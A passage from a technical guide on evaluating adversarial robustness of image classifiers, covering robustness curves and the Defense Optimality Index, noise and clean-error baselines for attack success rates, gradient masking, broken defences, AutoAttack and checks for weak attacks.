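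At 12,000 queries, the new method's combinations were at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 test models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. That comparison favours the new method, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks. At AutoAttack's usual perturbation budgets, the new method matched or beat it on all 13 models in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, but on only 5 in ℓ∞, where it was weaker by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack also used at most about 6,700 queries per image in ℓ∞, so for reporting a single number in that norm, the most popular one, it is still slightly stronger and takes fewer queries.

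To rank models, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that matches whichever model in the set is most robust on each image, meaning the one with the largest distance. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

The area under a robustness curve is simply the mean distance, because an image with distance d adds 1/N to the height of the curve from 0 to d. The index can therefore be written as

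$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d_g(x_i)}$$

where g ranges over all the models in the set. In the ten-image example, the larger distances are 9, 6, 14, 0, 7, 20, 5, 12, 6 and 10, which add up to 89. A's distances add up to 82 and B's to 69, so A has a DOI of 92% and B has 78%.

They then used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two in ℓ∞. These figures overstate the instability, because many of the models are nearly tied. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five CIFAR-10 models have between 64.2% and 65.8% robust accuracy, so a change of under two points can move a model by four places.

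Some of the reversals are much larger than that. At the customary ℓ2 budget, the model the paper numbers C19 has 71.1% robust accuracy and C9 has 58.9%. C9 overtakes C19 at larger budgets and is slightly ahead over the whole curve, with a DOI of 60.4% against 59.5%. C9 was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, and C19 only against ℓ∞. Neither the accuracy at one budget nor the DOI alone shows that which model is more robust depends on how much the attacker can change the input.

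Even a complete curve covers only one norm. C6 has the highest DOI of the CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞, but it is 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2.

### What a summary of the curve hides

The DOI removes the need to choose a reference ε, but the result still depends on the range of budgets covered. In the ten-image example, A has the larger area under the whole curve, 8.2 against 6.9. If the evaluator stops at 8/255, B has the larger area, 6.3 against 5.7. The DOI runs to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero and gives each grey level the same weight, so budgets that may change the correct label count as much as budgets too small to produce a visible change.

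The score also depends on which models are in the set. Model A would have a DOI of 100% on its own, but adding model B lowers it to 92%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and have published a fixed set for others to use. The problem is limited because all models share the same denominator, so adding a model changes every score but not the order of the models already in the set.

A more serious weakness is that a few easy images can dominate a mean. This has already happened in research on randomised smoothing, which certifies a radius for each image. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers on a data set with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images. The other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

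| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, 90% correct everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the evaluator uses more noisy copies for certification, and beyond 200 copies the useless classifier always ranks first. This happens because the certified radius grows very quickly as a model approaches perfect accuracy on the noisy copies. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% on one image adds as much to the average radius as raising it from 0% to 76% on another.

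Sun and colleagues then showed that researchers could exploit this by disregarding hard images in training and concentrating on easy ones. Their model achieved the best average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10. They also reviewed ten papers that customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim on the average radius without an improvement at every radius. Empirical distances don't grow in the same way, so the DOI is probably harder to exploit, but it is still a ratio of means. A few huge distances have little effect on the median, but it doesn't show how the curve behaves away from the middle.

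### Reporting both

A fixed threshold keeps results comparable, as in the RobustBench rankings of Croce and colleagues, and it takes less computation because an attack can stop as soon as it fools the model. An evaluator who states the threshold in advance also can't change it later to improve the result. With a curve, the evaluator can still cut off the horizontal axis, quote only the most favorable point, or choose whichever summary ranks the model they favor first.

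The best practice is to name one threshold in advance, report robust accuracy there as the main result, and print the whole curve beside it. The threshold gives other researchers a number they can compare, and the curve lets readers check whether a different threshold would change the ranking. The curve also shows accuracy at other budgets, such as 2/255, and any sudden drop just past the training budget. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the ranking if one curve is higher throughout. If two curves cross, the evaluator should say where and call one model more robust only for the budgets at which it leads.

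Even then, the ranking depends on the attack. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower it further. They call this conclusive, which is true for the attacks tested. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound on its robustness, so a new attack that works especially well against that model could reverse the order.

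Reporting both takes little extra computation, because one minimum-norm run gives the whole curve. The evaluator can then run a strong fixed-budget attack at the named threshold and combine the results image by image. If the minimum-norm attack needed a change of 11/255 to fool the model on an image but the fixed-budget attack did it within 8/255, the evaluator should replace the 11/255 with the size of the smaller change, so that the curve agrees with the headline number.

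## Baselines for an attack success rate

A robustness curve starts at ε = 0, where the attacker can't change the input and so causes none of the errors. Error rates at larger budgets still include these errors. To work out what the attack added, an evaluator needs the model's error rate with no attack, with random noise of the same size, and under simpler or older attacks. Each baseline rules out a different explanation for the result.

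### No attack

*Tutorial 10*, a notebook from a deep learning course at the University of Amsterdam, compares the error of the classifier ResNet-34 on clean images with its error under attack. It tests the model on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, and then repeats the test under an FGSM attack.

| | No attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| True label is not the top prediction | 19.10% | 93.56% |
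| True label is not in the top five | 4.30% | 60.52% |

The notebook's ε of 0.02 applies to normalised pixels and equals about 1.15 grey levels. The model classified 4,045 photographs correctly before the attack and 322 after it, so FGSM made it misclassify at least 3,723 that it had previously got right, an attack success rate of at least 92%. Clean error accounts for about a fifth of the 93.56% error rate after the attack. The notebook has no random-noise control, but its test function accepts any rule for altering images, so adding one would take a line or two of code to replace the gradient's signs with random ones.

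An attack success rate can be badly misleading without the clean error, which is the model's error rate on unmodified images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, counting every wrong label on an attacked image as a success. They used 27 of these attacks to generate images on an undefended ResNet-50, then tested the images on other models. Success rates ranged from 36.5% to 95.3% against VGG-16, which is also undefended, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% against an adversarially trained model, with most within three points of 40%. The table has no row for unmodified images, but the adversarially trained model probably mislabels nearly 40% of them, in which case most of the attacks barely raised its error rate.

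Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, avoided the problem by testing only on 5,000 photographs that all their target models classified correctly, so clean error is zero for every model. However, photographs that every model gets right are probably easier than average, so accuracy under attack may be higher than it would be on the full test set.

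### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model misclassifies 20% of test images with no attack, 23% with random noise, and 34% under an attack with the same perturbation budget as the noise. The first 20 points are errors the model makes without an attack, and random noise adds another 3. The remaining 11 points are due to the attack's choice of direction.

This subtraction compares totals, and totals hide images that move the other way. Noise sometimes corrects a wrong answer, and so can a transfer attack, because the attacker computed it on a different model. Suppose that 30 of the 200 images the model got wrong become right under the attack, and 20 become right under noise. The other 800 images, which the model got right, divide like this:

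| | Wrong under noise | Right under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong under attack | 40 | 130 |
| Right under attack | 10 | 620 |

The attack broke 170 of the 800 images, a success rate of 21.3%. Subtracting the totals gives 140, or 17.5%. Based on the totals alone, the rate could be anywhere from 17.5% to 42.5%, depending on how many wrong answers the attack corrected. Choosing the direction broke 130 images that noise did not, but missed 10 that noise broke, a net gain of 120, or 15% of the 800.

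Using the same images also allows a paired test. With noise, the model misclassified 50 images it had previously classified correctly and correctly classified 20 it had previously misclassified. By McNemar's test, a difference this large would be very unlikely if noise were equally likely to cause and correct errors.

Robust accuracy does not require subtracting a baseline. The 200 images that the model misclassified from the start count as errors, as do the 170 that it misclassified once attacked and the 10 that it misclassified only under noise. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 62%, although the 34% error rate under attack seems to imply 66%.

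### Matching the noise

"Noise of the same size" can mean several things. The table compares four kinds of noise for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Noise added to each value | Largest change | Typical ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Random sign: +8/255 or −8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Uniform between −8/255 and +8/255 | 8/255 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 8/255 | about 30/255 | 1.74 |
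| The same Gaussian, cut off at ±8/255 | 8/255 | 1.25 |

Random-sign noise is the closest match for FGSM, which also moves every value by the full budget. Uniform noise respects the budget but is only 58% as long as random-sign noise, so it makes the attack look better. Unclipped Gaussian noise of the right length exceeds the ℓ∞ budget on about a third of the values. For an ℓ2 attack, the evaluator can draw Gaussian noise and rescale it to the length of the attack's change on that image. Clipping to the valid pixel range shortens any of these, so the evaluator should measure the noise that remains in the finished images.

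The noisy images also need to go through the same processing as the attacked ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ImageNet model on photographs with heavy Gaussian noise. The model was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on a published set of similar images saved as JPEG files, even though the compression artefacts are hard to see. Anyone who compared attacked images in memory with noisy images from JPEG files could easily mistake noise for the better attack.

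### One draw or the best of 10,000

The four-pixel "cat" image has 16 possible patterns of random signs. At ε = 0.1, one of them flips the label to "dog" (a second leaves the score at exactly zero), and FGSM always picks the one that flips the label. A single random draw has a 1/16 chance (about 6%) of finding that pattern, but keeping the best of 50 draws raises the chance to 96%.

The gap can be far wider on a real image. If a single draw of noise has a 0.1% chance of fooling the model, the best of 10,000 draws will succeed more than 99.99% of the time. Although the noise is the same, a single draw per image is a control that measures the effect of an undirected change, while taking the best of 10,000 is an attack because it uses the model's answers to select the change.

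Carlini and colleagues recommend a random-search attack with at least 10,000 draws per image, which can reveal gradient masking. Using that attack's success rate as the noise baseline would overstate the effect of random noise, because the search counts an image as a success if any draw causes an error. A control can also use several draws per image to make it more precise, as long as the evaluator averages their results.

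### How much weaker noise is

Random noise usually does little because it is unlikely to point in a harmful direction. If a linear model has n weights of equal size m, FGSM moves its score by εmn. Noise that changes each input by ε with a random sign typically moves the score by only εm√n, because the changes mostly cancel. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, FGSM typically moves the score 28 times as far as noise of the same size.

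Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this for networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the image. A perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the label, where d is the number of input values. For a typical ImageNet photograph, √d is about 400. They also predicted that an attacker restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions would need a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the shortest. On four networks, with 1,000 images each, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times this prediction. The smallest subspace tested had m = d/100, where the factor is 10, so the tests support the factor of 400 only indirectly. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling for both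 kinds of noise in linear classifiers with random weights.

Ford and colleagues connected the two kinds of error more directly. If a linear model misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation σ per value, then the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times as far. Noise rescaled to a length of 0.23 would practically never fool this model, because it would have to push the score 55 standard deviations in the wrong direction.

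Neural networks came close to this prediction on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When noise with a typical length of 31.4 was added to a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at a distance of only 0.024. The network that deviated most from the formula was adversarially trained, and its errors were further away than predicted.

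These figures are from 2016 and 2019, and the networks are old by current standards. They explain why a matched noise baseline is usually just above clean error, but they can't replace measuring it on the model under test.

The noise baseline can also raise doubts about a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a lack of improvement doesn't prove that a defence fails, because the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues resisted small adversarial changes without being any more accurate in noise.

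### A one-step attack and an undefended model

A one-step attack such as FGSM needs only one gradient computation, so it is a natural baseline for an iterative attack such as PGD. If PGD succeeds on 60% of images and FGSM on 55%, the extra steps add only five percentage points. If FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, Carlini and colleagues suspect a mistake in the iterative attack.

That rule holds for white-box attacks but can fail for transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. An iterative version of FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for FGSM, but on VGG-16 FGSM did better, with 54.6% against 36.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the iterative attack overfitting the model used to compute it. Their published averages, 27.7% for the iterative version and 30.3% for FGSM, understate the gap in transfer because they include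 ResNet-50. Without it, the averages are 21.7% and 28.7% over the 12 models that the attacker had not seen. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), another large transfer study, excludes models used to compute the attack from its targets for this reason.

The same figures show why a defended model should be compared with an undefended one. Suppose FGSM at this budget causes a defended ResNet-50 to misclassify 49% of images. FGSM does no better on the undefended network, so this result is no evidence that the defence helped. An attack that succeeds on almost every image against the undefended model and on far fewer against the defended one is better evidence, though the defence may have disabled only that particular attack.

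The undefended model should differ from the defended one as little as possible. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence often comes with other changes, made to repair some side effect. They suggest removing the parts meant to provide security, keeping the rest, and attacking again. If the model still looks robust, the leftover changes are probably interfering with the attack. A new attack should be tested in a similar way, on defences already known to be broken or on a model built to be weak.

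### How often the target label appears anyway

For a targeted attack, the baseline is how often the model assigns the target label to unattacked images of other classes. In an example from *Tutorial 10*, the attacker pastes a small square patch onto photographs to make ResNet-34 classify them as "toaster", "pineapple" or one of three other labels. The test correctly excludes images that belong to the target class. Success rates range from 43.36% for the smallest lipstick patch to 98.72% for the largest pineapple patch.

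The notebook doesn't report the rate without a patch, but its clean error gives a rough idea. The model made 955 mistakes spread across 1,000 possible labels, or about one per label. It would therefore predict an average target label on about one in 5,000 images of other classes, or 0.02%, which is negligible here. An unoptimised patch of the same size would be a better control. The notebook mentions a demonstration of this kind, in which a small picture of a real toaster didn't change the model's answer.

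The code has a different problem. It tests each image with the patch in four random positions, but pastes each new patch onto the same copy of the image without removing the previous one. By the fourth test, an image can have four patches, and four of the smallest cover as much area as one of the largest. If the published rates came from this code, the rates for small patches are probably too high.

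The baseline matters much more when there are few classes or the target resembles the original. A model with ten classes and a clean error of 20% already assigns an average target label to about 2% of images from other classes, and with two classes, every error produces the target label. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that untargeted attacks mostly lead to related labels, such as another breed of dog. In *Tutorial 10*, an untargeted FGSM attack changed the predicted label of a great white shark to "dugong". Reports of a targeted attack from "shark" to "dugong" should therefore include how often an untargeted attack produces the same label.

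### Earlier attacks at equal cost

A new attack should beat the best earlier one when both have the same computing budget. Research on transfer attacks has often failed this test, mainly because many methods average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step, and each copy requires another pass through the network.

Li and colleagues examined three such methods, VT, IR and TAIG. VT, for example, computes 20 gradients per step on copies of the input with random noise. For each method, they built a baseline that made the same kind of random alterations and computed the same number of gradients but left out the method's main idea. Each baseline was stronger than the method it matched. Averaging the gradients probably accounted for most of the methods' strength, and the ideas that the papers promoted may have added nothing.

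In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found the same fault in comparisons with DI, an early attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. The original paper, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), reports that DI with momentum beat the winning entry in a 2017 competition by 6.6 points. Later attacks of the same type seemed to improve on DI, but some used several copies of the image per step while DI used one. When the number of copies was equal, DI beat all the later attacks of this type that Zhao and colleagues tested.

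In Wang and colleagues' 2026 results, averaged over 13 models, DI succeeds on 49.6% of images and Admix, a later attack that uses several copies of each image, succeeds on 56.6%. But DEM, which is essentially DI averaged over several copies with different amounts of resizing, succeeds on 68.1%.

Wang and colleagues also criticise later attacks, such as AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), for failing to beat the older VMI-FGSM (52.7%). The criticism is fair if those attacks were presented as the best available, but the figures don't show which attack would do best with the same number of gradients. They gave every attack ten steps. At VT's usual setting, VMI-FGSM, which is VT with momentum, would have computed about 20 times as many gradients as a method that needs one per step.

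Step counts can also mislead because more steps don't always help a transfer attack. Zhao and colleagues found that extra steps sometimes made momentum-based attacks worse. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, so that readers can see whether one attack ran for too few steps or another for too many.

A weak baseline can also make a new method look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues added several published methods first to a basic iterative attack and then to a stronger one. The stronger attack combines momentum with four kinds of random alteration but still uses one copy per step. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacked models, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

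| Method added | Basic attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| ILA++ | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |

NAA lowers accuracy by 19 points when added to the basic attack but does not improve the stronger one. FIA improves the basic attack by more than 11 points but weakens the stronger one by almost 12. Both would have looked like clear advances in a paper that used only the basic attack as a baseline.

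### Different models, different visibility

The choice of models can also reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues ran the same attack using either ResNet-50 or ViT-B, a vision transformer, as the source model on which the attacker computes the change. VGG-19's accuracy was 2.7% on examples from ResNet-50 and 28.3% on examples from ViT-B. ViT-B was the better source for attacking Swin-B, another transformer, which had 23.3% accuracy on examples from ViT-B and 47.7% on examples from ResNet-50. A new attack computed on one source therefore can't be compared fairly with an old attack computed on another, and results on a few similar targets may not hold for others.

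Target models should also be tested with their normal preprocessing. Many studies feed altered images straight into the network, although a deployed classifier would usually resize and crop them first. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, restoring those steps raised average accuracy under attack from 86.2% to 87.8%. This 1.6-point difference is small, but some papers claim improvements of about the same size.

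Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget may not be equally visible. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks using five measures of visibility and a user study. Almost all of the transfer attacks made more noticeable changes than plain PGD at the same budget, so some of their advantage may come from making more visible changes. Transfer studies also tend to use large budgets. Wang and colleagues use 16/255 on ImageNet, four times the RobustBench budget, and Li and colleagues use 8/255. An evaluator can account for visibility by reporting one of the five visibility measures beside the success rate, or by lowering the budget of the more visible attack until the two are equally visible and then comparing their success rates again.

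## When an attack fails because it is weak

A weak attack lowers the success rate just as a robust model would, so a low rate may reflect either.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran FGSM and PGD on a small MNIST classifier with a clean accuracy of 98.63%.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
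| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

Someone who ran only FGSM at ε = 0.15 would have reported almost twice the accuracy measured under PGD. The PGD figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so at ε = 0.3 a black pixel that starts at 0 can't use the whole budget. This limit hardly matters here, because the model misclassified almost every digit anyway, but it could matter on a more robust model.

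Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence that rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels. It raised accuracy on the PGD images at ε = 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56%, and the gain was at least 14 points with each of five random seeds. But they had computed the images on the undefended model, without accounting for the rounding, so the 46.56% measures how well those images transfer to the defended model. An attacker who knew about the rounding might do much better, and Hummel and colleagues rightly present the defence only as an illustration.

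### A loss with a flat region

Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons for an attack to fail on a model that isn't robust. An image with a single pixel is enough to show how it works. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.50 and the budget is 0.10, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.40 to 0.60. There are two classes, which means the model is wrong when the loss is above ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is

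$$L(x) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if } x \ge 0.46 \\ 0.2 + 20\,(0.46 - x) & \text{if } x < 0.46 \end{cases}$$

The model is wrong for every pixel value below about 0.435, which covers more than a sixth of the permitted range, but FGSM still fails. The gradient at the original value of 0.50 is zero, so its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't change. PGD started from the original image gets the same zero gradient at every step, so it never changes the pixel, however many steps it takes.

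A random start helps if it lands below 0.46, where the slope leads down to 0.40 and a wrong answer. The chance of that is 30% for one run and 97% for at least one of ten. In a real image, which has thousands of pixels, the useful region can be a far smaller share of the budget.

A slight slope can mislead the attack even more than a flat region. Suppose the loss rises by 0.01 as the input goes from 0.46 to 0.60. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves to 0.60, where the loss is 0.21. PGD moves there too from any start above 0.46, then stops and appears to have converged. Trying eleven evenly spaced values would find the wrong answers at 0.40 and 0.42 without using a gradient.

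### Three rounds of broken defences

Defensive distillation, an early and well-regarded defence, produced a flat region by accident. Its designers trained one network, then trained a second with the same architecture on the first one's output probabilities. In both rounds they divided the network's scores (logits) by a constant T, such as 100, before converting them to probabilities, but they left out the division at test time. Known attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against the undefended network and 0.5% of the time against the distilled one.

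In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner explained why. The network had learned to produce scores about T times larger to make up for the division. The absolute values of its scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. If the top label leads its only rival by 5, the rival gets a probability of 0.7%. If it leads by 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, and both the probability and the gradient round to zero in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

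Carlini and Wagner's attacks used the scores instead of the probabilities, and they succeeded on 100% of images in ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The average ℓ2 change they needed had almost no correlation with T (−0.05), whereas the older attack had failed more often as T rose. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 search also worked again once the attacker divided the scores by T. The same fix did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

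Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers claimed resistance to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of masked gradients and developed an attack technique to overcome each.

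| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: a step such as rounding has no useful derivative | Run the step as usual, but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient (BPDA) |
| Stochastic gradients: the model changes the input or itself at random | Average the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT) |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence runs a very long chain of computations | Search over a different variable, chosen so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain |

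The rounding defence of Hummel and colleagues is a simple case for BPDA. With 16 grey levels, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.533, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD wouldn't change the image. BPDA rounds the pixel when it computes the prediction, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but usually good enough over many steps.

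Under these attacks, four of the seven defences that masked gradients fell to 0% accuracy, and the others fell to 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. One of these, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* puts the share of defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. It then broke all thirteen of the defences it selected, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Many of their designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Others had chosen a loss that can reach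 its maximum while the model's answer is still right, so even a perfect search could fail. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques.

The same paper found that adding adversarial training to a new defence often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, the model doesn't learn to resist them.

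### AutoAttack

If so many experts get this wrong, a standard attack that needs no tuning would be useful. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for this purpose. It combines four attacks, each of which compensates for a weakness in the others. With it, they found lower robust accuracy than published for nearly every model they tested.

- **APGD with the cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.
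- **APGD with the DLR loss** is the same search with a loss that large scores can't flatten. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- **FAB**, the minimum-norm attack, looks for the nearest decision boundary, also for nine wrong labels.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, judging only by the model's scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

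The DLR loss, short for "difference of logits ratio", is a direct answer to the problem with distillation. In its basic form it is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the true label's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the scores are 5 for the true label and 3 and 1 for its rivals. The cross-entropy loss is 0.14 and the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, the cross-entropy loss becomes zero to within rounding, and its gradient disappears. The DLR loss is still −0.5, because the factor of 100 cancels.

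The robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models, given in the table, shows why one attack isn't enough. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual training loss, and Atzmon and colleagues produced a model with very large scores. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the loss jump. The last model uses the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

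| Defence | As published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

An evaluator who ran only the first attack on the first model would have reported a robust accuracy of 89.5% for a model that can be fooled on every image. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.3%, and the attack without gradients was the most effective. The results for the adversarially trained model are much more believable, because the three gradient attacks give accuracies within a percentage point of each other and the attack without gradients is less effective.

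### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence, not the ultimate attack. It can't be the ultimate attack because they chose its four component attacks before the new defence existed.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", the defence whose attackers accidentally exceeded their budget, is a good example. It adds noise to the image, processes it at several resolutions, and combines the predictions of several layers using CrossMax, a rule that subtracts the highest scores and then takes a high-ranking score for each label instead of averaging. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each change improved their corrected attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

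| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Combining this attack with a second adapted one reduced robust accuracy to 10.9%. The test used only 100 images, so the 95% interval around 11% runs from about 6% to 19%, still far below 61.8%. The largest single drop came from replacing CrossMax, and AutoAttack has no means of identifying which component to replace.

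One of the original arguments for this defence was that attacks on it produced recognisable shapes, as attacks on many robust models do. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this but found that the model was still not robust.

### Checks on the attack itself

Some signs of a weak attack are visible in the results. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend much the same checks.

| Check | Reason |
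|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | A one-step attack is a special case of a many-step attack, so extra steps should only help |
| A larger ε never lowers success | The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does |
| With no limit on ε, success reaches 100% | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Doubling the number of steps changes little | If success is still rising, the search hasn't finished |
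| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack and has the gradients as well |
| Random search finds nothing new | Blind sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a directed search missed |

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They also mention a defence that took a million steps of gradient descent to break. A limit of 100 steps is hard to justify as part of a threat model, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

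Evaluators should compare white-box and black-box attacks image by image. Totals can hide a group of images on which only the black-box attack works, and those images are the best place to look for the reason the white-box attack failed.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a ResNet-20 kept some accuracy under attack even with no limit on ε. FGSM, a single-step attack, also reduced one version of the network to 0% accuracy, while every iterative attack using the cross-entropy loss left that version with some accuracy. The researchers concluded that the gradients were masked and then improved the attack.

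A failed check is a reason to improve the attack, but it doesn't prove that the model is weak. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein's Square Attack, a black-box attack, reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD, a white-box attack, reduced it only to 90.57%. The gradient attacks had clearly missed some adversarial examples, yet the model still kept 88.50% accuracy against all four attacks together.

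Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat five of these signs as a sufficient test for masking. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the signs don't cover every kind of masking. Checking that a model has no rounding or other non-differentiable steps doesn't rule out masking either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models.

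Designers sometimes argue that a check doesn't apply to their defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) breaks a defence called Sabre by correcting one line of its code, and includes the designers' replies to its criticisms. One reply is that gradient-free attacks and random noise were outside the threat model, which covered only gradient-based white-box attacks. But the checks use these attacks to test whether the gradient attack works. The threat model also restricts the attacker to one kind of method, when a real attacker would use any that succeeded. Another reply is that many steps would beat one step only if the attack stopped changing an image once the model misclassified it. An attack that continues and turns a wrong answer back into a right one is faulty, and comparing it with a one-step attack can reveal the fault.

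### Six ways to fail

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of debugging into measurements that a program can make while the attack runs, and lists six failures.

| Failure | Warning sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | BPDA |
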